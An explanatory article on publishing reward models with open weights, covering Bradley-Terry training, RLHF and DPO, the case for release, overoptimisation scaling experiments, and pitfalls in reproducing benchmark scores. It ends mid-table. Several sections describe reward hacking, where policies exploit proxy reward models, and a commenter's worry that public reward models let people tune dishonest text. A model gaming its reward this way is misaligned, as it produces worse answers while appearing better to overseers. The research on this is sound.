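# Publishing reward models with open weights: research reproducibility, auditing and the risk of misuse

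## What a reward model is and what a public release contains

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score standing in for human preference. Developers use reward models to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. RLHF is useful because people can usually tell which of two answers is better, but nobody has managed to express the difference as a formula that a computer could maximise.

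For years, most reward models stayed inside the organisations that trained them. Since 2024, companies, universities and individual researchers have published many on model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face that host model files and documentation and let publishers control access. These releases usually have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the training data and code are also released. Outsiders can then repeat training experiments and inspect the preferences that the developer built into the reward model. They can also use its scores to train another model for purposes the publisher did not intend.

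### How training produces a score

Training starts from an existing language model, the base model. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns it into a long list of numbers, its internal state. The last layer converts this state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the next token is chosen using these scores. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with a scalar head, a small layer of weights that turns the network's last internal state into one number, the reward. In the standard code, printed in Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, the head takes the internal state at the final token of the response, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer.

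A new scalar head outputs meaningless numbers until it is trained on preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more responses and a label for the better one. Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024), who published an early open recipe for training reward models, show a typical pair in which a user asks how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The preferred response suggests telling her how much the user enjoys and appreciates her cooking, while the rejected one asks about making an effort to have "more harmonious interactions". The label records which response was preferred but not the reason.

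To turn such labels into scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

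The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose that, partway through training, the network scores the cooking advice at 1.2 and the rejected reply at 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the advice is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. The training step raises the first score and lowers the second, with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability, here 0.31. The same arithmetic for other margins shows where the learning happens:

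| Reward margin | Predicted probability | Loss | Force of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (wrong order) | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the network gets wrong dominate the updates, and pairs that it already separates by a wide margin hardly matter.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding 100 to both does not change it. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the loss also does not fix the level of scores for one prompt relative to another. NVIDIA therefore warns on the model card for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* that a higher score means a better response only among responses to the same prompt. The spread of scores also varies between models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) measured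 how far the scores of several public reward models shifted when a pronoun in a sentence changed from male to female. The average shift, taken by occupation and ignoring direction, was 26.975 points for one model and 0.002 for another. The paper attributes this gap to the models' different score scales and does not interpret it as a difference in bias.

Training a reward model takes modest computation by the standards of language model training. Xiong and colleagues trained one from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in about 11 hours on eight A100 processors. Lambert says that one pass over the data is normal because further passes lead to overfitting. The choice of data matters more. When Xiong and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on general chat comparisons alone, it correctly ranked 45% of the safety pairs in a public test, slightly worse than guessing.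 Adding 30,000 safety comparisons raised that to 80% and barely changed the results for ordinary chat and reasoning. This suggests that how a reward model scores responses to harmful requests depends mostly on which pairs the developer included.

Human annotators also disagree with one another, which limits the accuracy a reward model can reach on the test sets they label. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put that limit at 60 to 70% for the older test sets.

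Developers have tried many changes to the basic loss, but Lambert finds that none has become standard. Meta, for instance, added a term for the strength of each preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Other reward models predict ratings. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* has a head that returns five of them (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), mostly on a scale from 0 to 4. For users who want a single reward, NVIDIA recommends a weighted sum in which correctness has a weight of 0.74, helpfulness 0.3 and verbosity −0.33. Few reward models have such explicit weights; in a Bradley-Terry model, the equivalent weighting is implicit in billions of parameters.

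### What people do with the score

The original use is reinforcement learning. Here the developer wants high rewards, but also wants the policy to stay near the language model it started from, because a policy that chases the score without restraint will find its flaws. Researchers call the result overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Xiong and colleagues write the usual compromise as an objective with a penalty (their symbol for β is η):

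$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{base})$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In this formula and the ones below, "base" means the language model from which the policy starts, which may or may not be the network from which the reward model started.

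The objective has an exact solution. Write x for the prompt and y for a response, and let Z(x) be the sum of base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses. With a little algebra the objective for one prompt becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the policy and the distribution base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the one that makes it zero:

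$$\text{policy}(y|x) \;\propto\; \text{base}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training reweights what the base model could already produce. Suppose that, of the two replies about cooking, with their margin of 0.8, the base model gives the better one 20% of the time and the worse one 80%. With β at 1, the better reply rises to about 36%. With β at 0.2 it reaches 93%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.8%. A response to which the base model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β that works with one downloaded reward model may be useless with another that scores on a different scale. Real training only approximates this optimum. Xiong and colleagues describe the usual reinforcement learning algorithms as extremely unstable and inefficient, and blame them for the open-source community's difficulty in reproducing RLHF.

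Solving the same equation for the reward gives the implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\text{policy}(y|x)}{\text{base}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two responses to the same prompt. The rest can be computed from two language models, one from before training and one from after. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. So anyone who publishes a DPO-trained chat model together with the model it was trained from has also published a reward function, perhaps without meaning to.

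That reward function may be poor. Lambert and colleagues tested several such pairs of models alongside dedicated reward models. On older preference test sets, the implicit reward of Tülu 2 70B, a DPO-trained chat model, scored 52.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The highest-ranked dedicated reward models scored 71 to 75%.

A second use of a reward model, best-of-N selection, does not require training the policy. A developer samples N responses from a language model, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Each answer therefore requires N times as much generation. The selected responses can also serve as training examples for the next version of the language model, a procedure called rejection sampling fine-tuning.

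Reward models also filter and label data, often for other reward models. Skywork, a company based in Singapore, collected 40 million preference pairs for its second generation of reward models and kept 26 million. In the automated stage, a language model relabelled a pair whenever the current best reward model contradicted its label or had low confidence (Skywork, 2025). Skywork also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 well-chosen pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the set, beat the best 70-billion-parameter reward models of the time. NVIDIA presents its 340-billion-parameter reward model mainly as a tool for filtering and labelling data, and says in its *Nemotron-4 340B* announcement that over 98% of its own alignment data was synthetic. When so much of the training text is machine-written, the choice of filter strongly affects what the final model learns.

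### Scalar, generative and process reward models

The network described so far is a scalar reward model, which returns one number for a complete response. A cost model is built the same way but trained on labels of harm, so a high score is bad.

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution. Annotators mark every step of a mathematical argument as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the head learns to predict the mark at the end of each step. Each label applies only to its own step and, as Lambert points out, need not indicate whether the solution is making useful progress. An outcome reward model is easy to confuse with a process reward model, but its training labels cover only the final answer. It predicts at every token whether that answer will be right, so a faulty argument that reaches the correct number counts as a success. Names on the hubs do not reliably show a model's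 type. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B has "ORM" in its name, the usual abbreviation for an outcome reward model, but its developer trained it on preference pairs weighted by how much better the preferred response was.

A generative reward model keeps the word-prediction layer and produces a judgement in text. In the simplest version, a developer gives an ordinary language model a prompt, two answers and instructions for judging them, then extracts the verdict from its output. More recent ones are trained specifically to judge. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* takes a conversation and a written principle and scores how well the response satisfies it, so the user can change the standard of judgement without retraining the model.

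Whether generative reward models judge better than other kinds is unsettled. Lambert writes that they tend to trail other reward models on the standard tests. Skywork claimed in July 2025 that its 8-billion-parameter scalar model beat the latest generative ones on general preferences, but acknowledged that it did slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on tests of objective correctness. Developers have still adopted generative reward models for serious training runs. NVIDIA, for example, used one for RLHF on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter language model released in June 2026.

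### What a release may hold

"Open" covers a wide range, from a bare file of weights to everything needed to train the model again. A release on a hub can include:

- Weights, the trained parameters of the network including the scalar head. This is the one part that every open-weights release has.
- A configuration file with the dimensions of the network and the type of its head. Common software treats a scalar reward model as a text classifier with a single output, and so the example code from Xiong and colleagues loads theirs through a function named "sentiment-analysis", with an option set to return the raw score.
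- The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and with it the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Xiong and colleagues ask users to apply the template before scoring anything. Templates can also add text of their own: those of some Llama 3.1 models insert a default system message, and the reward model scores it along with the rest.
- A model card: a page of documentation on intended use, training data, test results and limitations.
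- The preference data, or a link to it. HelpSteer2, behind NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model, contains ten thousand English response pairs under a Creative Commons licence.
- Training code, with settings such as batch size and learning rate.
- A licence, which may differ between the weights, the data and the code.

Actual releases are less tidy than this. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* release contained a folder of weights, a 4.55-megabyte tokenizer file, a README of about 9 kilobytes, and an empty LICENSE file. The applicable licence, the NVIDIA Open Model License, appeared in the page's metadata and on the model card, where NVIDIA confirms that commercial use and modified versions are allowed.

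Developers also reuse published data in later releases. The developer of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B built its training set from Skywork's public preference pairs and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label how strong each preference was. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore caution that if the two developers' models have the same bias, the shared data may be part of the reason.

### From a few public models to routine use

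An early public example is the reward model for summaries from OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). The paper's repository contains code to run the trained model, and OpenAI released 64,832 human comparisons with it. A handful of other reward models followed in 2022 and 2023, including SteamSHP, PairRM, UltraRM and Starling. It was hard to tell which was best because several of the new preference datasets had no test set.

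In March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, released RewardBench, a test set and public leaderboard for reward models. The accompanying paper by Lambert and colleagues covered more than 80 models, including chat models scored through their implicit reward. Wang's *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that the leaderboard had more than 140 models by 1 October 2024. Skywork had released its first series in September 2024. The leaderboard probably contributed to this growth by giving small teams a visible target, but better open base models arrived in the same months, and their effect is hard to separate from the leaderboard's.

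*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) also credits RewardBench with a burst of activity among academic and open-source developers, and claims that "no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model". That is wrong as written, because NVIDIA released its 340-billion-parameter reward model in June 2024 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward that October. Wang reports the 70-billion-parameter model at the top of RewardBench, the leaderboard from which Christian and colleagues picked their ten models in January 2025. OpenAI's summarisation model is another counterexample, though a narrow one.

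NVIDIA used the 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a chat model by reinforcement learning and published both. Even the weaker claim, that no major laboratory had released a reward model it used in this way, is therefore false. NVIDIA went further with Nemotron 3 Ultra, releasing training recipes, data and reinforcement learning environments alongside the checkpoints.

The claim describes the usual division of labour fairly well. Christian and colleagues mention Meta, Mistral AI and Google as publishers of open language models. All ten reward models in their study start from Meta's Llama 3 family or Google's Gemma 2, but neither company trained any of them. They came from the hub accounts Skywork, nicolinho, LxzGordon, Ray2333 and RLHFlow. AI2 has since published reference reward models for the second version of RewardBench.

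Figures for actual use are rough. In July 2025 Skywork reported more than 750,000 downloads over nine months for its first series. This is the company's own count, from a press release, and its wording covers datasets as well as models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded the totals that Hugging Face displayed for the previous 30 days on 27 July 2026, for the five reward models they studied most closely:

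| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench score | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | 92.8 | 77,305 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 8 billion | 90.5 | 42,101 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 87.6 | 634 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 7 billion | 83.2 | 437 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 95.0 | 84 |

These numbers indicate little about how many people use the models, because every request for files counts as a download and one automated pipeline that fetches a model on every run can generate thousands. They do show that use is concentrated, with two models from 2024 accounting for 99% of the downloads in the table. The Skywork model still had this many downloads a year after its maker published successors it described as better. The model with the highest benchmark score had the fewest downloads. Size is a likely reason, since a model with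 8 billion parameters fits on one good graphics card and one with 70 billion does not. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model needs sixteen H100 processors to run, and its page on the hub has shown as few as 47 downloads in a month.

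## Deciding which parts to publish so that others can repeat the work

Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that companies should publish their reward models even if they kept their language models private. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) found very few descriptions of what reward models could do or how developers trained them. *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, called the reward model the only piece of RLHF that researchers had never had meaningful access to.

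The essay starts with the "alignment tax", safety researchers' term for whatever a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, divides it into lost performance, development effort and delay. A public reward model saves other developers most of the effort and delay, because somebody has already collected the data and trained the network. The essay claims that the performance tax is negative, meaning that alignment improves performance, because human raters had preferred models trained with RLHF to untuned ones a hundred times their size. It also predicts that outside experts would improve a public reward model, much as volunteers improve open-source software. ChatGPT, for example, miscounted syllables in haiku, perhaps because few poets had rated its verse.

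The other arguments are that more people could look for ways a reward model breaks down while the stakes are still fairly low, and that the public could see which values it rewards. The essay's examples are political bias and a refusal to argue in favour of fossil fuels. The essay says such values should be "visible to all and decided on by the people".

The case for inspection has held up better than the prediction that experts would contribute. The audits by Christian and colleagues and by Ghazaryan and Dönmez both depended on downloadable weights. Outside contributors have mostly been teams reusing another team's preference pairs, sometimes with extra labels from a language model, rather than experts such as poets correcting haiku.

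On safety, the essay argues that a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, so a public reward model adds little to what anyone's language model could do. It says worries about mass misinformation are a reason to be cautious about releasing powerful language models. The safety argument is hard to reconcile with the claim about the hundredfold gain. If RLHF makes a model that much more useful to ordinary people, it presumably makes it more useful to people with bad intentions too. The two claims are consistent only if misuse depends on a model's latent abilities and hardly at all on how easily someone can draw them out.

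According to the essay, companies with huge computing clusters would keep their competitive advantage after giving the reward model away, because only they can train the best language models. They would also gain expert ratings that no single company could collect. NVIDIA has since published several reward models, but it sells processors and has less to lose from free models than a company that sells access to its own models.

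One commenter "hesitantly" disagreed, arguing that public reward models would "get over optimized" and that the backlash against the results might undo the benefit, so it would be better to publish the language models trained with them. The essay's author asked whether the worry was that less competent organisations would overfit to the reward model and produce worse assistants than OpenAI or Anthropic could, and agreed that this was a fair objection. The commenter instead replied that once anyone can query the reward model, people can tune dishonest text until it scores well, as websites do to rank well in search engines. The author then suggested publishing one reward model for training and keeping a second hidden for testing.

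### Measuring overoptimisation without human judges

OpenAI researchers had already measured overoptimisation with much the same arrangement. Measuring it with people is expensive, because somebody has to judge fresh responses at every stage of training and the effects are so small that detecting them takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

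Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and labelled the response with the higher gold model score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They scored the results with the gold model, which had played no part in the optimisation.

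They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-N the standard formula, using natural logarithms, is:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. Writing d for the square root of the divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

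$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight β used earlier. In the best-of-N curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

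With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, one standard deviation above its starting value. This means choosing from about 150 responses. The gain disappears entirely at 16 nats, but getting there would take about 24 million responses per prompt. Best-of-N overoptimises slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

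The best-of-N curve has stronger support than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions at N = 60,000. They chose the form of the reinforcement learning curve after seeing the data. That curve also has an infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain why gold scores eventually fall. Suppose that the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed and centred on zero. Then, for responses with a given proxy score:

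$$\text{expected gold score} = \text{proxy score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial version of this problem, in which the proxy is accurate except among its highest-scoring responses, which it ranks in reverse order. The larger N is, the more likely best-of-N is to pick one of those responses.

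Gao and colleagues give an example of this, using a proxy with 12 million parameters and the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it selected a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With N = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages. But a gold model that scores an answer about potholes above the correct one is an imperfect substitute for a person. Gao and colleagues give this as their main limitation, because the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

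The results on what makes overoptimisation worse are useful for judging the commenter's objection. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A KL penalty worked only as a form of early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting a run into k rounds and retraining the reward model on fresh labels before each would add βd log k to the final gold score. People who download a fixed reward model can't get this gain unless they can collect their own labels. They can still stop early if they have a second, independent judge, so the author's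 suggestion of a hidden test model seems sensible.

### Repeating the experiment with public models

Outsiders could not rerun this experiment exactly, because every network in it belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 series and the paper announces no release of the models, labels or code. It does give the model sizes, the amounts of data and the PPO settings. The design itself needs nothing secret, because any reasonably good reward model can serve as the gold model, and producing labels then only requires running it. Publishing weights alone therefore lets other people run experiments of this kind that would otherwise need human annotators.

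Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did this with a public 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a project for simulating human feedback. The policy and the proxies came from Pythia, a family of open language models. Under PPO, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had in OpenAI's experiments. With best-of-N, they struggled to see a fall until they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs, a rate chosen to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Limited compute is one likely reason for the difficulty, since they stopped at N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and even that took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. They call the reproduction qualitative, so it supports the shape of the curves but provides little evidence about the coefficients.

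Later experiments have used other gold models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with models from Meta's OPT family. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used a reward model based on Mistral-7B to compare an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with two alternatives. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used NVIDIA's public Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained their own gold model and tested generative judges. The table identifies each experiment by its gold model.

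| Gold model | Parameters of the proxies | Method of optimisation | Result by gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | Best-of-N and PPO | Rose, then fell |
| AlpacaFarm, 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | Best-of-N and PPO | Rose, then fell; hard to see under best-of-N without mislabelled pairs |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | PPO | Rose, then fell |
| Mistral, 7 billion | About 2 billion | Best-of-N, up to N = 405 | The ordinary model had the highest proxy score and the lowest gold score |
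| Nemotron, 70 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | Best-of-N and reweighting | Peak gain grew very slowly with more comparisons |
| Qwen3 judge, 32 billion | 0.6 to 14 billion | Online DPO | Policies ended, on average, below their peak |

The general pattern has appeared in several model families, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI's networks. But all of these experiments use one network to judge another, and in three of them (OpenAI, OPT and Qwen3) the proxies came from the same family as the gold model and may share its mistakes.

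Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the amount of preference data affects overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed divergence in nats, the best possible gain grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and nothing in the data helps to rank the others. At most, anyone can pick the best of those 2M. If quality is normally distributed, the best of many draws exceeds the average by a margin that grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

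Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on datasets across that range and recorded the highest gold score each reached. The formula had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy labels. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for very slow growth. The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so it cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. It also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

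Even so, the result is a reason for publishers to state how many comparisons they used. In this theory, ten times as much data supports at most about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-N. People who download a reward model can apply this rough guide only if they know the size of its dataset.

### What variation between training runs hides

Two reward models trained on the same data can behave differently under optimisation. Coste and colleagues trained proxy reward models in sets of five, varying only the random seed, which determines the scalar head's starting weights and the order of the training data. In one set, optimising against the proxy with the worst validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against some proxies with better losses did. If a publisher trains one model and reports only its validation loss, users cannot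 tell whether optimising against it will lead to overoptimisation.

Differences between seeds can also be useful. Coste and colleagues combined the five proxies by taking the lowest of their scores, or by taking the average and subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{combined reward} = \text{mean of the scores} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

With an ensemble, a response that exploits a flaw in one proxy gains little unless the others share it. In best-of-N, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). Under PPO, either ensemble method prevented overoptimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold score. Publishing the weights from several seeds would let users build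 an ensemble without training anything. A single network with three heads gave similar results in the OPT experiment and takes much less storage.

The stage at which training stops matters too. Raychev and colleagues trained judges to pick the better of two short stories. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The judges then labelled pairs for online DPO, a form of direct preference optimisation in which the policy keeps generating new pairs as it learns. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher-scoring policy in seven of eight comparisons. Among the checkpoints (saved copies) of one reasoning judge, the one from step 250 trained a better policy than the one from step 300, even though it agreed with the gold model less often (79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3%).

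This evidence is suggestive at best. Raychev and colleagues did not average over seeds, so chance may explain part of the difference between checkpoints. Their gold model is a verdict-only judge, which may favour policies trained by judges of the same type. When they asked a larger Qwen3 model to compare outputs from the two groups, it chose those of policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a highly rated policy began with the same line. But accuracy may still be an unreliable guide to which checkpoint trains the best policies, and others can't test this if only the most accurate checkpoint is published.

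### Levels of release

| What the developer publishes | What others can do | What they still cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the tokenizer, chat template and configuration | Re-score responses, inspect the preferences, train policies, use the model as a gold model | Which comparisons led to a preference, and whether a second training run would give a similar model |
| Weights and preference data | Retrain the model, remove or replace groups of pairs, search the data for test questions | Whether a retrained model differs because of the settings or because of chance |
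| Weights, data, code, seeds and checkpoints | Repeat training with new seeds, measure the variation, choose another checkpoint | Whether the labels reflect what people want |

Developers such as Skywork filter their preference pairs and usually publish only the ones they keep. Someone who retrains on those pairs relies on the filtering decisions but cannot test them. Even the fullest release may not let others reproduce the scores exactly, because hardware and numerical precision vary.

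Code can reveal details that a description of the method would hide. Raychev and colleagues' code gave their reasoning judges a point for a correct verdict and a bonus point for getting the pair right in both orders. The training algorithm then rescaled the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. The bonus doubled every correct reward in a group, so the rescaling cancelled it and, as the paper explains, it had essentially no effect on training. A reader who had only a summary of the method might well have credited the bonus with making the judges more consistent.

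For the same project, Raychev and colleagues have published their training code, recipes and numerical results, but they no longer have the final settings for every run. Their original description limits prompts to 512 tokens and responses to 2,048, while the surviving launch script uses limits of 500 and 1,500. They cannot say for every curve which limits applied. The script also saved weights only every 50 steps, while evaluations took place every 10, so many points on the curves may have no saved model to examine. Outsiders can redo the analysis, but to repeat the training in full, they also need access to the models and datasets.

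Aouad and colleagues used a public gold model and listed their training settings down to how they initialised the scalar head, but their paper doesn't mention releasing code or the trained proxies. Someone could rebuild the experiment from the description, but they would have to generate and score 600,000 training responses again.

Developers could easily include much of what they leave out. The settings file for each run is a few kilobytes, and the number of comparisons takes one line on a model card. Extra seeds require more compute because each one needs its own training run. But five seeds of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, stored at 16 bits per weight, take up about 80 gigabytes, so a developer who has already trained them has little reason to publish only one.

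## Repeating a published score

Anyone who downloads a reward model can run a cheap first check by scoring the publisher's test set and comparing results. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. A scalar reward model involves no random sampling, so the same weights and the same text ought to give the same accuracy every time. In practice the result also depends on how the software prepares the text and how the processor does the arithmetic. To match a published score:

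1. Fix the revision, the identifier of one saved state of the files. Without it, the hub serves the newest version. PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v1.0-cost* repository, for example, has a history of nine changes, one of which converted the weights to another file format.
2. Apply the chat template that the developer used in training, and print one formatted example to see that it looks right.
3. Turn truncation off, or set a limit longer than any test item, and check that every text still has its end token.
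4. Set the padding. Texts in a batch differ in length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with dummy tokens on the left or the right.
5. Use the same numerical precision as the publisher.
6. Use the same batch size, which is the number of texts the program processes at once.
7. Confirm that the head returns one number per text. A warning about newly initialised weights may mean that the software did not load the trained head.
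8. Find out whether a high score means good or bad, for instance by scoring a harmless greeting and a plainly harmful answer.

### One model, three batch sizes

RewardBench also includes a command that measures any reward model's accuracy on any preference dataset. A user ran it three times on a model from PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, with test pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback, changing only the batch size. The accuracy was 0.429 at batch size 1, 0.476 at 2 and 0.480 at 3.

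The RewardBench team dropped other work to investigate and reported its findings in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*. The team traced most of the variation to the models and to Transformers, the Hugging Face library that runs them, rather than to its own code. It also found several separate faults, some in models other than the user's.

One problem involved DeBERTa, an older architecture that some reward models use. The team put five identical copies of a text in one batch and got five different scores, from −1.98 to −2.74. A model of another type gave all five copies the same score, −1.1133. The team concluded that the Transformers library did not properly implement batching for DeBERTa and gave no warning. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can produce a similar pattern, but putting the model in evaluation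 mode rules this out. The test with identical copies takes seconds and works on any version of the library.

Truncation caused a different problem in a batch of five texts for a reward model based on Mistral-7B. The tokenizer had cut two of the texts short and removed their end tokens, although the team had set it to add one. Both also began with two start tokens, probably because the template and the tokenizer had each added one. The model card for PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the model that the user had tested, shows how much the score depends on which token it is read from. The card lists the score at each of the 28 tokens in a short exchange of greetings, and the last one, −10.75, is the result. Truncating the text by one token would change the result to −11.56, and truncating it by ten would change it to −4.84.

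The team also found that "many, many" reward models had more than one output, because the classifier format that Transformers uses for them allows any number. Some need several outputs because their developers trained them on several ratings, and others come with code that picks the right one. For the rest, it is unclear which output is the reward.

Position encoding is a more general source of variation. Most modern language models use rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating parts of the model's internal state by an angle that grows with that position. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors in this step can differ between configurations. The team found that higher precision reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

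Finally, the user had run the model on raw text. For this model, the instructions on PyPI's *RewardBench* page specify the "pku-align" template, which adds a fixed opening phrase and labels for the two speakers.

### What the reruns show

The team repeated the test with truncation off and padding on the left, and tried two other models. Converting the accuracies it reports into correct pairs out of 985 gives:

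| Model and settings | Batch size 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
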